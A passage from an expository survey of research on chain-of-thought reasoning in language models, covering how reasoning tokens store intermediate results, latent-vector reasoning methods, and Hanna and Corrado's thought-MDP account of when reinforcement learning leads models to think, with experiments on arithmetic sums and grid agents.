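A variable in a computer program holds a value that later instructions read, so changing the value changes the result. Most of the edited multiplications fit that description. The comparison is weaker in that an ordinary program goes on with the new value, while a language model still has the question in its context and can work out the old value again or do without it. The shortcuts are examples of this. The partial products that did not match their digits could be too, though they could also be plain mistakes.

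A model can't overwrite an intermediate result it has already written. It can only write a corrected value later in the text, so the old value remains and attention has to pick out the right one.

It is also unclear whether results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model apply to larger ones. Zhu and colleagues used artificial tasks because in ordinary word problems it is hard to tell which tokens store values. Their fine-tuning taught the model a single written procedure for problems it could not solve unaided, which is where one would most expect a model to depend on its chain. A larger model can do more in one pass and may need the stored values less. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which general-purpose models ignored details of their own chains.

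### How much work fits between two values

A chain can skip some intermediate results, as the Catalan program did when it wrote every second number. Zhu and colleagues tested how far this can go by merging neighbouring vectors for five-by-five grids, which reduced the array of stored totals from five by five to three by three. The model then had to do as many as three rounds of comparison and addition between one stored total and the next, instead of one. Accuracy barely changed for totals of one or two digits but dropped almost to zero for larger ones.

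Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to small numbers being easier to calculate. The numbers' position in the grid may also matter, because totals below 100 occur mostly near the top left, where there are few earlier squares to take into account and skipping one adds little work.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the next total from each layer of the network. The probes could not read the total until around layer 20, whether or not the vectors had been merged. If one round of comparing and adding takes most of the layers, the network may not have enough for three. But this limit was found in a model that had gone through its training data once, and the multiplication experiments of Bai and colleagues show that a different training method can sometimes fit much more work into the same layers.

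### Vectors without a prescribed code

In other experiments, the model has to learn how to store results in vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two methods of training a model for continuous latent reasoning, Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time during training. CODI trains the same model both to write a chain and to answer after a fixed number of vectors, and it trains the model's internal state just before the answer to match in both cases.

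Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for stored results in a three-layer CODI model. The model's task was to multiply the current number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

On problems this short, the researchers could read the intermediate result at all six vector positions. They applied activation patching to runs with a wrong second input. Copying activations from a correct run at the marker that opens the vector sequence could restore every answer, and doing so at the first two vectors also helped considerably. Copying them at later positions had no effect, although the result was readable there. Being able to read a value from a vector therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it at that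 position.

With four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. When Liang and Pan switched to prime divisors, accuracy fell and the intermediate results largely disappeared. They argue that division by 50 often erases information about earlier inputs. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so the model can store less about the earlier inputs. With a prime divisor, the earlier inputs generally keep affecting the answer, so the model has more to store.

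The evidence on Coconut gives less support to the storage account. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's vectors serve mainly as placeholders and tend to pick up superficial correlations. By contrast, *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which CODI's vectors alternate between storing results and computing with them. Training a model to replace written steps with vectors evidently doesn't guarantee that the vectors store what the steps stored.

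### Which tokens a model can do without

Researchers can remove tokens from an ordinary written chain and see how the model's output changes. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, removed them one at a time. At each step, their method tests the deletion of each remaining token separately, then removes the one whose deletion least reduces the probability the model assigns to the answer and the remaining reasoning. Repeating this ranks all the tokens in the chain.

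As tokens were deleted from reasoning chains for 1,000 school word problems, equations and mathematical symbols lasted longest, while pronouns and similar references were removed early. The ranking changed as the chains got shorter, so a token's importance depended on which other tokens remained. The attention a token received from later tokens also predicted the effect of deleting it, with a correlation of 0.88. Weaker models learned more from these shortened chains than from chains cut to the same length by other methods.

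This fits the idea that chains mainly store results, but the scoring may exaggerate the pattern. Deleting a token also removes that token's own probability from the score, so the method tends to keep tokens that are easy to predict, such as the result of a sum that has just been written out. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür scored only the probability of the answer, symbols were still kept longest, but by a smaller margin. They caution that the rankings are not causal explanations of what the model computes.

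A chain may also contain results that the model no longer needs. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can keep reasoning after losing most of its earlier text. "Markovian" means that what happens next depends only on the current state. The paper's method, Delethink, lets a model write about 8,000 tokens and then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the chain and roughly the last 4,000. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats for a total of up to 24,000 tokens.

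The software also clears the KV cache at each cut and reprocesses the surviving text, so any results hidden in the vectors at deleted positions are lost along with the tokens. After a cut, the model can use only the text that remains.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model under these conditions. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat the same model trained with access to all 24,000 tokens. Larger models could work this way without special training. With 16,000-token chunks, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 161 questions in a graduate-level science set, compared with 159 when it had access to its whole chain.

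Models differ in how much text they need to carry over. Several small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did about as well carrying over 1,000 tokens as 7,000, while Qwen3-30B did better with more. Even 1,000 tokens is two or three textbook pages, enough for many intermediate results, and a model can redo some of the work it has lost. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the small models rarely finished within their budget. Large crosswords also caused trouble, because the model must track the grid and all the words it has found, which may not fit in the text it carries over.

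## Reasoning tokens as thought actions: the formal model

Serial depth and storage explain how reasoning tokens can help once written, but not why training would lead a model to write them. If the reward depends only on the final answer, these tokens earn no reward themselves and delay the answer. In June 2025, Hanna and Corrado proposed a formal model of this situation. They treat each reasoning token as an action and ask when model-free reinforcement learning will favour actions that earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. "Model-free" means that the agent does not learn or use a model of the environment.

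### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning deals with an agent that acts in an environment one step at a time. The standard way to describe this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. For a given state and action, p gives the probability of each next state and r gives the reward. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

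Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if the agent's first action earns it, 0.9 if the second does and 0.81 if the third does.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

v(s) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

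where E stands for the average over whatever is random. It also helps to have a value for a single action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, lands in s′ and follows the policy from then on. That is worth

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Policy iteration finds an optimal policy by repeating two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Policy improvement then switches each state to the action with the highest q, keeping the current action if it ties for the highest. The new policy is never worse than the old one, and with finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds.

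A model-free learner can't do this exactly, because it doesn't know p and has to estimate values from experience. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration anyway, arguing that practically all model-free methods can be understood as approximations of the same two steps.

### Adding thoughts

A thought MDP has three further parts, which makes the full tuple

⟨S, A, p, r, γ, T, C, p_T⟩

T is the set of thought states, C is the set of thought actions, and p_T determines which thought state follows a thought action. The policy now depends on both the environment state s and the thought state τ, and it selects an action from A ∪ C. An environment action changes s and may give a reward, but leaves τ unchanged. A thought action changes τ, leaves s unchanged and gives zero reward. Both take one time step, so discounting applies to both.

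Hanna and Corrado make three assumptions:

1. Each thought action leads to exactly one new thought state, with no randomness.
2. No reward is negative. Otherwise an agent facing a penalty could put it off by thinking forever.
3. From every state, some policy has a chance of reaching a positive reward. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

(Their formula for the second assumption requires every reward to be greater than zero, but this must be a slip, since their explanation and examples allow rewards of zero.)

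They also assume that the world waits while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for writing text or playing a board game, but not for driving a car, where the agent would have to think and act at the same time.

The main example is a corridor of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, or switch between two thought states, τ₀ and τ₁. It gets a reward, which we can set at 1, when it reaches the goal. The initial policy always moves left, away from the goal, in τ₀ and always moves right, towards it, in τ₁. The discount factor is 0.9.

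### The best policy never thinks

An agent three steps from the goal that moves right three times gets a reward worth 0.81 on its third action. If it first uses a step to switch to τ₁, it gets the reward on its fourth action, when it is worth 0.729. Thinking first wastes a step for any agent that would have moved right anyway.

More generally, an optimal policy for a thought MDP never takes a thought action (Proposition 4 in Hanna and Corrado's paper). The agent can always ignore its thought state and follow the best policy for the ordinary MDP. Thinking cannot improve on that policy, because thoughts affect neither the environment nor the rewards. The best achievable value of s, written v*(s), is therefore the same in every thought state. By the third assumption, it is greater than zero.

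Now suppose that an optimal policy did take a thought action in some state s. It couldn't think forever, because then it would earn nothing. So after some number k of thoughts it takes an environment action, still in s, and the value of the whole course is

γᵏ · v*(s)

With γ below 1 and k at least 1, this is less than v*(s), which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal. The core of the published proof is that the agent could have done better by taking the same environment action immediately. This depends on the agent being able to choose, without thinking, the action it would have chosen after thinking.

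### When learning favours a thought

If optimal policies never think, thinking can only appear on the way to one. Theorem 5 gives a condition for this. Suppose the current policy takes an environment action in (s, τ), and let c be a thought action that leads from τ to τ′. Since c earns nothing and leaves s alone, its value is simply the discounted value of the same state with the new thought:

q(s, τ, c) = γ · v(s, τ′)

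Policy improvement will replace the current action with c only if c is worth more, so

v(s, τ) < γ · v(s, τ′) ≤ v(s, τ′)

The agent learns to take a thought action only if, behaving as it currently does, it would do better from the new thought state than from the old one.

That can only happen if the policy already behaves differently in the two thought states. Hanna and Corrado therefore treat an agent's policy as a collection of sub-policies, one for each thought state, and thinking as a way of choosing among them. They also describe a thought action as a step of policy improvement that the agent applies only to its current state. The agent learns nothing new from the thought. In the corridor, it could already reach the goal, but only in τ₁.

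For a language model, this would make a chain of thought a way to reach a context in which the model already answers well. A model that is poor at adding five numbers but good at adding two can write out partial sums, so that each step adds only two numbers.

The proof does not depend on what a thought means. The token that switches to τ₁ could be the word "right", the word "left" or a dot, and the theorem would hold as long as the policy moved right afterwards. A token can therefore work well as a thought action without describing anything.

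### How thinking comes and goes

The corridor shows how the condition plays out over several rounds of policy iteration. At the start, every square is worth 0 in τ₀, because the agent walks away from the goal. In τ₁, the square next to the goal is worth 1, the next one 0.9, and the one three steps away 0.81. For an agent on that last square, in τ₀, the options compare as follows:

| Round | Think first | Move right | Choice |
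|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | Think |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.729 | Think (tie) |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 | Move right |

In the first round, moving right has a value of zero because the policy would go back left from the next square. Acting directly has a value of 0.81 only once the policy has also learned to move right from the squares nearer the goal. In the second round, the policy has learned to think and then move right on the next square, so moving before thinking has the same value as thinking before moving. By the third round, the policy moves right from the next square without thinking, so thinking first only adds a delay.

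The agent never goes through a phase of thinking first in the square next to the goal, because moving right earns the reward at once. Direct movement then spreads by one square per round. After four rounds, the agent moves right directly from the four nearest squares and still thinks first in the five farther ones. After nine rounds, it no longer thinks first in any square. The policies that Hanna and Corrado show after one, four and ten rounds follow this pattern.

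Thinking appears early because a single change, switching to τ₁, gives the agent a complete good policy. Without the thought, the agent has to learn the right move on every square along the way. Once it has, the discount makes thinking the worse choice. The length of the thinking phase depends partly on the tie-breaking rule, which favors the current action. If ties went to moving instead, every square would switch to moving right in the second round.

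### Several thoughts in a row

Corollary 8 extends the theorem to two thoughts. Suppose c leads from τ to τ′ and c′ leads from τ′ to τ″, and a single round of policy improvement selects both. Then

v(s, τ″) > v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

so each thought leaves the agent better placed than the one before. The proof applies Theorem 5 twice.

The agent stops thinking when another thought would not raise the value enough to make up for the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, each thought has to raise the value by more than a ninth. Ten thoughts would have to multiply it by almost 2.9, which is impossible if the agent already had an even chance of success.

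Some tokens in a trained model's chain may not have improved its prospects, because the corollary applies only if both thoughts enter the policy in the same round. Suppose that acting at once is worth 0.5 in τ, 0.4 in τ′ and 0.9 in τ″. In the first round, the agent in τ doesn't think, because moving to τ′ is worth only 0.36. But the agent in τ′ learns to go on to τ″, which raises the value of τ′ to 0.81. In the second round, thinking in τ is worth 0.729, more than acting at once. The final policy therefore thinks twice, although the first thought would have left the original agent worse off. Similarly, an opening such as "let me define some variables" might not help until the model has learned what to write next.

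### Finding the reward by chance

Policy iteration computes exact values, so it identifies a good thought state even if the agent has never visited it. A real learner has to find the reward first. For this case, Hanna and Corrado use a measure of difficulty from *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023).

In the worst case, only one sequence of actions leads to a reward. With A actions and episodes of T steps there are Aᵀ sequences, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Most problems are much easier. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m runs of some exploration policy (by default, random actions), and commits to the first action of the sequence that did best on average. It then does the same for the next step. This takes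 T²·Aᵏ·m steps in total. Writing m as a power of A turns the total into T²·Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m

for the best choice of k and m. H is the effective horizon, and it is roughly how far ahead the learner has to search exhaustively. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2.

The measure matches practice fairly well. PPO, a widely used algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 of 155 deterministic game environments. Across those 95, the bound based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best rival bound. The measure also captured how training time changed when PPO started from a pre-trained policy instead of from scratch, which matters here because language models always start that way.

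Proposition 7 concerns problems where the only reward is for reaching a goal. Let p be a probability such that the exploration policy has at least that chance of reaching the goal, whatever state it is in and whatever action it takes first. The effective horizon is then at most

1 + log_A(log(2T) / p)

The 1 stands for a single step of exhaustive search, and the fraction for the number of runs it takes to come across the goal. Now give the agent two thought states. Its chance of reaching the goal is at least p₀ if it stays in τ₀ and at least p₁ if it is in τ₁, and it switches from τ₀ to τ₁ with probability at least p_c. Thought actions lower the bound if

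p_c · p₁ > p₀

Suppose an agent succeeds one time in a thousand without the thought (p₀ = 0.001) and one time in five with it, and produces the thought one time in twenty (p_c = 0.05). The probability that it produces the thought and then succeeds is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, ten times p₀, so the number of runs in the bound falls by a factor of ten. If the agent never produces the thought on its own, p_c is zero and the good sub-policy doesn't help.

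The proposition shows only that an upper limit on the difficulty falls, and the true difficulty may not fall with it. The comparison also doesn't include the extra actions the algorithm has to try once thought actions are available. Language models constantly rely on generalisation, the ability to use in one state what worked in a similar one, but the effective horizon does not account for it, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out.

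### Which tokens are thoughts

In the usual treatment of text generation, which Aghajohari and colleagues set out, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. This makes no distinction between thinking and answering. Hanna and Corrado divide the same text in two:

| Thought MDP | Language generation |
|---|---|
| Environment state | The question and the tokens so far that belong to the response |
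| Environment action | Writing a token that affects how the grader evaluates the response |
| Thought state | The tokens so far that do not affect the evaluation |
| Thought action | Writing a token that does not affect the evaluation |
| Reward | 1 if the final response is correct, otherwise 0 |

Thought actions and environment actions use the same vocabulary, so the token alone doesn't determine which kind of action it is. If a model writes 21208 in its working and again as its answer, the first is a thought action and the second is an environment action. DeepSeek-R1 marks the boundary with a pair of tags, and the program that checks the answer ignores the text between them. When a user only asks a model to think step by step, the program that extracts the answer sets the boundary. In an exam that gives marks for working, the same partial sums would count as environment actions.

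The three assumptions carry over reasonably well. Adding a token to the text has only one possible result, and a reward of 0 or 1 is never negative. The third assumption fails once the model has written a wrong digit in its final answer, which it can't change, but at that point more thinking wouldn't help.

Some training schemes break the rule that thoughts receive no reward. DeepSeek's reward for keeping the reasoning in one language depends directly on the tokens in the chain, so training with it favors certain thoughts whether or not they help with the answer.

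### Options, memory, planning and hidden computation

Thought actions resemble several older ideas in reinforcement learning, and Hanna and Corrado explain how they differ. In the options framework, the agent chooses among ready-made sub-policies, which is much like choosing a thought state. But the agent chooses an option and takes its first action in the same time step. In a thought MDP, this takes at least two steps, and more if the agent has to go through several thoughts to reach the sub-policy it needs. The basic options framework leaves out this extra time needed to switch.

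Other researchers have given agents actions that write to a memory, because those agents can't see everything that matters about their situation and need notes about the past. An agent in a thought MDP already has all the relevant information, and its thoughts change how it uses that information. The model can still see the five numbers that a partial sum came from, so by this standard the sum changes how well the model acts on those numbers rather than serving as a reminder of them.

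Look-ahead planning, as in chess programs, uses a model of the environment to simulate possible moves before choosing one. Like a thought action, it improves the decision in the current state and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. But a thought MDP involves no prediction or search. It also accounts for when the agent should stop thinking, whereas planning programs usually search for as long as the application allows. Some agents learn to choose both their planning steps and their real moves, but they take a fixed number of planning steps before each move, so they don't learn when to think.

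Planning can also happen inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose network learned to propose and evaluate future sequences of moves, although its training was model-free. This planning is part of how the policy computes its next action, whereas a thought action is itself an action the policy chooses. In a language model, the same distinction separates computation inside a forward pass from the tokens it produces, and the thought MDP covers only the tokens.

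### A necessary condition

Theorem 5 runs in one direction only. If learning selects a thought, the new thought state must have a higher value. The converse is false, and the corridor contains a counterexample. On the square next to the goal, τ₁ is worth 1 and τ₀ is worth 0, yet the agent never learns to think there, because moving right is worth 1 and thinking first only 0.9. For learning to select the thought, its discounted value has to beat every direct action, not just the one the agent currently takes:

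γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every environment action a

Hanna and Corrado overlook this when they apply the theorem to language models. They argue that if forcing a model to reason raises its accuracy, then by the theorem reinforcement learning will lead it to think. A rise in accuracy meets the necessary condition, but it doesn't show that thinking beats the best direct answer. Thinking probably does beat it for a model that gets almost nothing right without a chain of thought.

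The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the value of each thought, but actual training is much cruder. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), methods such as GRPO, which is common in training reasoning models, typically give every action in an attempt the same credit for the final result. A useless thought in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This should average out over many attempts, since useless thoughts also appear in failed ones, but until then a chain can fill up with useless tokens.

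### Training without a discount

In the corridor, thinking declines because each thought reduces the reward by 10%. Language models usually face no such penalty. Jiang and colleagues note that the discount factor is typically 1 when the reward comes from checking the final answer.

With γ = 1, the proof of Proposition 4 fails, because γᵏ · v*(s) equals v*(s) no matter how many thoughts come first. Theorem 5 still holds, so thinking can emerge during training, but nothing in the model would make it disappear later. In the corridor, an agent that had learned to think first would have no incentive to stop. For a language model, the only remaining disadvantage of thinking is the risk of running out of tokens before it has answered.

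A discount can also be too strong. Suppose the partial sums that raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 96% take 40 tokens to write. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, the 96% shrinks to about 1.4%, and the model would do better to guess. Thinking starts to beat guessing at a factor of about 0.93, and at 0.999 the discount barely lowers the 96%. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thoughts could have a milder discount than actions, to reflect how much time they take.

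Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, reintroduce a discount into language model training. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Tokens in the final answer don't reduce the reward. This distinction between thoughts and environment actions has practical consequences. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on school word problems fell by 0.5% to 1%, partly because the model shortened its answers by leaving zeros off long numbers.

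For γ close to 1, they show that the expected reward is approximately

P · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where P is the chance of success and L the average length of a successful attempt. The first factor dominates, so the best policy maximises accuracy and uses length only to choose between equally accurate policies.

In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, the chains got shorter at about the same accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91%. On the 2025 AIME, Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1,264 tokens to 800 and its score rose from 14% to 19%, a difference of only one or two of the competition's 30 problems. The similar accuracy is partly due to selection, because they reported only discounts that had not reduced accuracy in training. When they tried stronger discounts on a smaller model, responses got even shorter but accuracy could fall.

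### Policies that cannot represent the best answer

Thinking became easier to avoid in these experiments, but it didn't disappear. The most likely reason is that the proof of Proposition 4 assumes the agent can immediately take the action it would have taken after thinking. This assumption is harmless in a corridor, where it means changing one table entry from "think" to "right", but it is doubtful for a language model. To write 21208 straight after the five-number sum question, the network must do the whole addition in a single forward pass.

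An optimal policy is ordinarily the best of all possible policies, but a network of fixed depth can represent only some policies, and the best of those may well use thought actions. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem allows for this because it concerns the best policy within a restricted set. If no policy in the set answers directly with the same accuracy, a discount factor close enough to 1 will shorten the chain but never remove it. Hanna and Corrado raise the related possibility that an agent with too little capacity for all its tasks may never have learned some of them, or may have forgotten them, and that thinking could let it use the skills it still has in new ways.

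Even a network that could represent the direct answer might not learn it. The corridor agent has only nine squares to learn and revisits each one every round. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose five four-digit numbers in order, so a language model will rarely get the same addition problem twice. To answer directly, it has to learn a general method that fits into one forward pass.

The two obstacles lead to different predictions. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so enough training with a discount could in principle lead a model to stop writing partial sums, just as it stops thinking in the corridor. The five-object shuffle is probably outside TC0, so a model that must handle lists of every length would keep thinking however long it trained.

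## Tests of the thought-action model

The main claim of Hanna and Corrado's theory is that a policy's starting abilities decide whether thinking emerges, because learning selects a thought only if the policy does better after it. They looked for this condition in existing language models, then built a small grid world where they could watch an agent learn to think. Other researchers have studied what reinforcement learning changes in real reasoning models. They weren't testing the theory, but their results bear on its main claim.

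### Sums of five numbers

If a correct answer earns 1 and there is no discount, the value of a thought state is the chance of answering correctly, so Hanna and Corrado estimated it by accuracy on the five-number sums. In one example, the numbers were 5709, 2890, 4937, 6482 and 6850. After the first equals sign, the prompt with partial sums continued with 8599, the total of the first two numbers, followed by the three numbers still to be added. Two more such steps brought the running total to 13536 and then 20018, so the prompt ended with "20018 + 6850 =", for which the correct answer is 26868.

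The results for all eleven models were:

| Model | Correct without partial sums | Correct with partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 0.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.9% | 91.5% |
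| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 85.2% |

The smallest gain is 28 percentage points, far more than chance could produce with 1,000 sums, so the theory's condition holds for these models and tokens.

The individual figures are less reliable. In the Qwen family, larger models did worse without the partial sums, and with them the 3B model did only half as well as the 1.5B model. Adding 20018 and 6850 should not be harder for the larger of two related models, so the format of the prompt may have caused some of the errors. In the condition without thinking, models could still write their own steps after the equals sign, so Hanna and Corrado scored the eventual answer. The low scores suggest that the models rarely wrote such steps successfully.

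Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train any of these models, so the test doesn't show whether they would learn to think.

### An easier problem or a better sub-policy

The condition is easy to meet, because any model that can copy meets it on any problem for some string of tokens. If the prompt had continued with "26868 =" instead of the partial sums, almost any model would have copied the number and scored close to 100%. In the formal model, writing 26868 in the chain is a legitimate thought action. Learning depends on whether the model ever writes such a string itself.

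Hanna and Corrado didn't measure p_c, the chance that a model produces the thought. The search condition from the formal model, p_c · p₁ > p₀, gives a rough idea of how high p_c would have to be. Qwen2.5-7B has a 0.961 chance of success with the thought (p₁) and 0.051 without it (p₀), so it would have to write correct partial sums in about one attempt in 19. Qwen2.5-3B would need to do so in nearly one in five, and for Llama-2-7B any chance above zero would be enough.

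It is also unclear why the partial sums helped. They may have led the model to select a skill it already had, much as τ₁ does for the agent in the corridor. Or they may have supplied 20018, a number the model needed but could not compute in one pass.

The formal model allows both readings, because it puts no limit on the number of thought states, but the second fits the sums better. In the corridor, one thought works from every square, whereas the sum of four four-digit numbers can be anything from 4,000 to 39,996, and only one of those values helps with a given problem. Describing 20018 as a choice among existing sub-policies would require a separate sub-policy for each possible value. It seems more natural to say that the model has a single skill, adding two numbers, and that the chain gives it a new number to add.

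A few changes to the prompt could separate these explanations:

- **The last addition alone.** The prompt would be just "20018 + 6850 =". If Qwen2.5-7B scored about 96% on such sums, the easier problem would account for the whole gain.
- **Wrong partial sums.** If the last partial sum read 20118, an answer of 26968 would show that the model had added the number it was given.
- **Filler of equal length.** Dots would replace the partial sums. Any gain would have to come from the extra token positions, as in the filler experiments that other researchers have run on other tasks.
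- **A worked example.** The prompt would first show a different sum solved step by step. This would cue the method without supplying any of the numbers needed.
- **Self-written steps.** The model would write the partial sums itself, so that its mistakes in the first three additions counted too. This would also provide an estimate of p_c.

The worked example would need careful scoring because selection and computation can both occur in the same chain. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models that saw such examples then wrote out their own steps. The cue led the model to select a procedure, which the model then used to compute new values.

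### Four agents on a grid

Hanna and Corrado's second experiment did include training. An agent on a five-by-five grid could move in four directions or output one of three symbols, A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. A stood for the task of going to the bottom right corner, B for going to the top left, and C for doing both in that order.

The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that wandered between the two corners. At each step, the agent had a one-in-four chance of drawing a new symbol, which could be A or B but never C. Otherwise, it took the shortest route to the matching corner. The transformer learned to go back and forth, occasionally outputting a symbol for a new destination. Its policy depended on the whole episode so far, so a symbol could influence its later moves.

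The researchers then trained four agents on task C using REINFORCE, a basic model-free method, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Two agents started from the pre-trained transformer and two from scratch, and only one agent in each pair could output symbols.

| Agent | Result on task C |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, with symbols | Learned fastest |
| Pre-trained, without symbols | Learned, but much more slowly |
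| From scratch, with symbols | Did not learn |
| From scratch, without symbols | Did not learn |

The agents that started from scratch never found the reward often enough to learn from it, with or without symbols. The theory predicts this, since symbols don't help a policy that doesn't respond to them.

At first, symbols made up about 30% of the successful thinker's actions, close to the rate in the behaviour it had imitated. During training the share fell to about 15%, close to that of an efficient episode, which has two symbols in 14 steps (about 14%). The researchers watched a trained agent output A, go to the bottom right, output B and go to the top left. Training had removed the superfluous thoughts and kept the two useful ones. A fully optimal policy would drop those too, as the corridor agent eventually does, but this agent still used them.

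Hanna and Corrado had not expected the pre-trained agent without symbols to learn, but they found that its moves could serve as cues. After two or three moves down in a row, the policy tended to continue towards the bottom right corner, as if it had output A. Such sequences are harder to discover than a single symbol, which would explain the slower learning.

In the formal model, an environment action leaves the thought state unchanged. A transformer that reads its own history does not separate the two, because every action changes what the policy responds to next. In language models, too, the first words of an answer shape the rest of it, even though the grader reads them.

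The grid experiment is a clear example of a thought selecting a skill. The symbol A contains no information about where the agent is or which route it should take. But the researchers built the environment so that selection would work, and no task on the grid required the agent to compute and store a new value. The experiment shows that model-free learning can discover useful cues in a pre-trained policy, but it provides little evidence about what a partial sum does.

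### Starting abilities in language models

If thinking depends on the starting policy, the same training should succeed with some language models and fail with others. DeepSeek found this while developing its reasoning models, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on competition problems, and the models' chains of thought grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek attributed the difference to capacity.

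Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same paper describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-7B, that did improve. DeepSeek chose it because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from the output of earlier reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. It did not learn from scratch, though, since its earlier training presumably included many solutions written by people.

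In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

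Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's text already showed four habits more often than Llama's did: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

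They also ran the kind of controls that the addition test lacked. When the examples contained empty chains, or placeholder tokens matching the length of the real chains, Llama's score stayed at about 30% to 35%. When the examples had the right habits but reached wrong solutions, Llama did as well as it did with correct examples. Examples with the right habits seem to have raised p_c in the search condition, the chance that the model would produce a useful kind of thought during training.

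Llama learned from the examples with wrong solutions when to do a calculation, but it still had to do the calculations for new puzzles. To check whether 8 × 35 overshoots a target, for example, it has to work out 280. The correctness of the numbers in the examples didn't matter, but this isn't good evidence for selection over computation, because the wrong numbers were in the training examples and not in the chains that the model later wrote.

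Later in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts (for example, that 280 is too high) and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The search continued without these comments, so they were evidently not essential to it.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the variety of habits matters too. They had a stronger model examine a small model's mistakes, write instructions for avoiding them, and produce 8,000 example solutions that followed those instructions. Small models fine-tuned on these examples gained more from reinforcement learning on school mathematics and logic puzzles than models trained on rule-generated solutions or on Gandhi and colleagues' four habits. The method matched the examples to each model's weaknesses, which could also explain the gain.

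### What reinforcement learning changes

It is hard to know which strategies an ordinary pre-trained model has at the start of an experiment. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this by teaching the strategies to Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used arithmetic modulo 11 and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could rely less on what it already knew.

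In one type of problem, the model received a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In the other type, the model received the operations and the result and had to find the starting number. The natural strategy is to work forwards on the first type and backwards on the second, undoing one operation at a time. Each strategy also works on the other type, but requires clumsier algebra.

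The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three got about 80% of short problems right. Reinforcement learning then used longer problems, with six to nine operations, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy on new problems of that length changed as follows:

| Strategies taught beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After |
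|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
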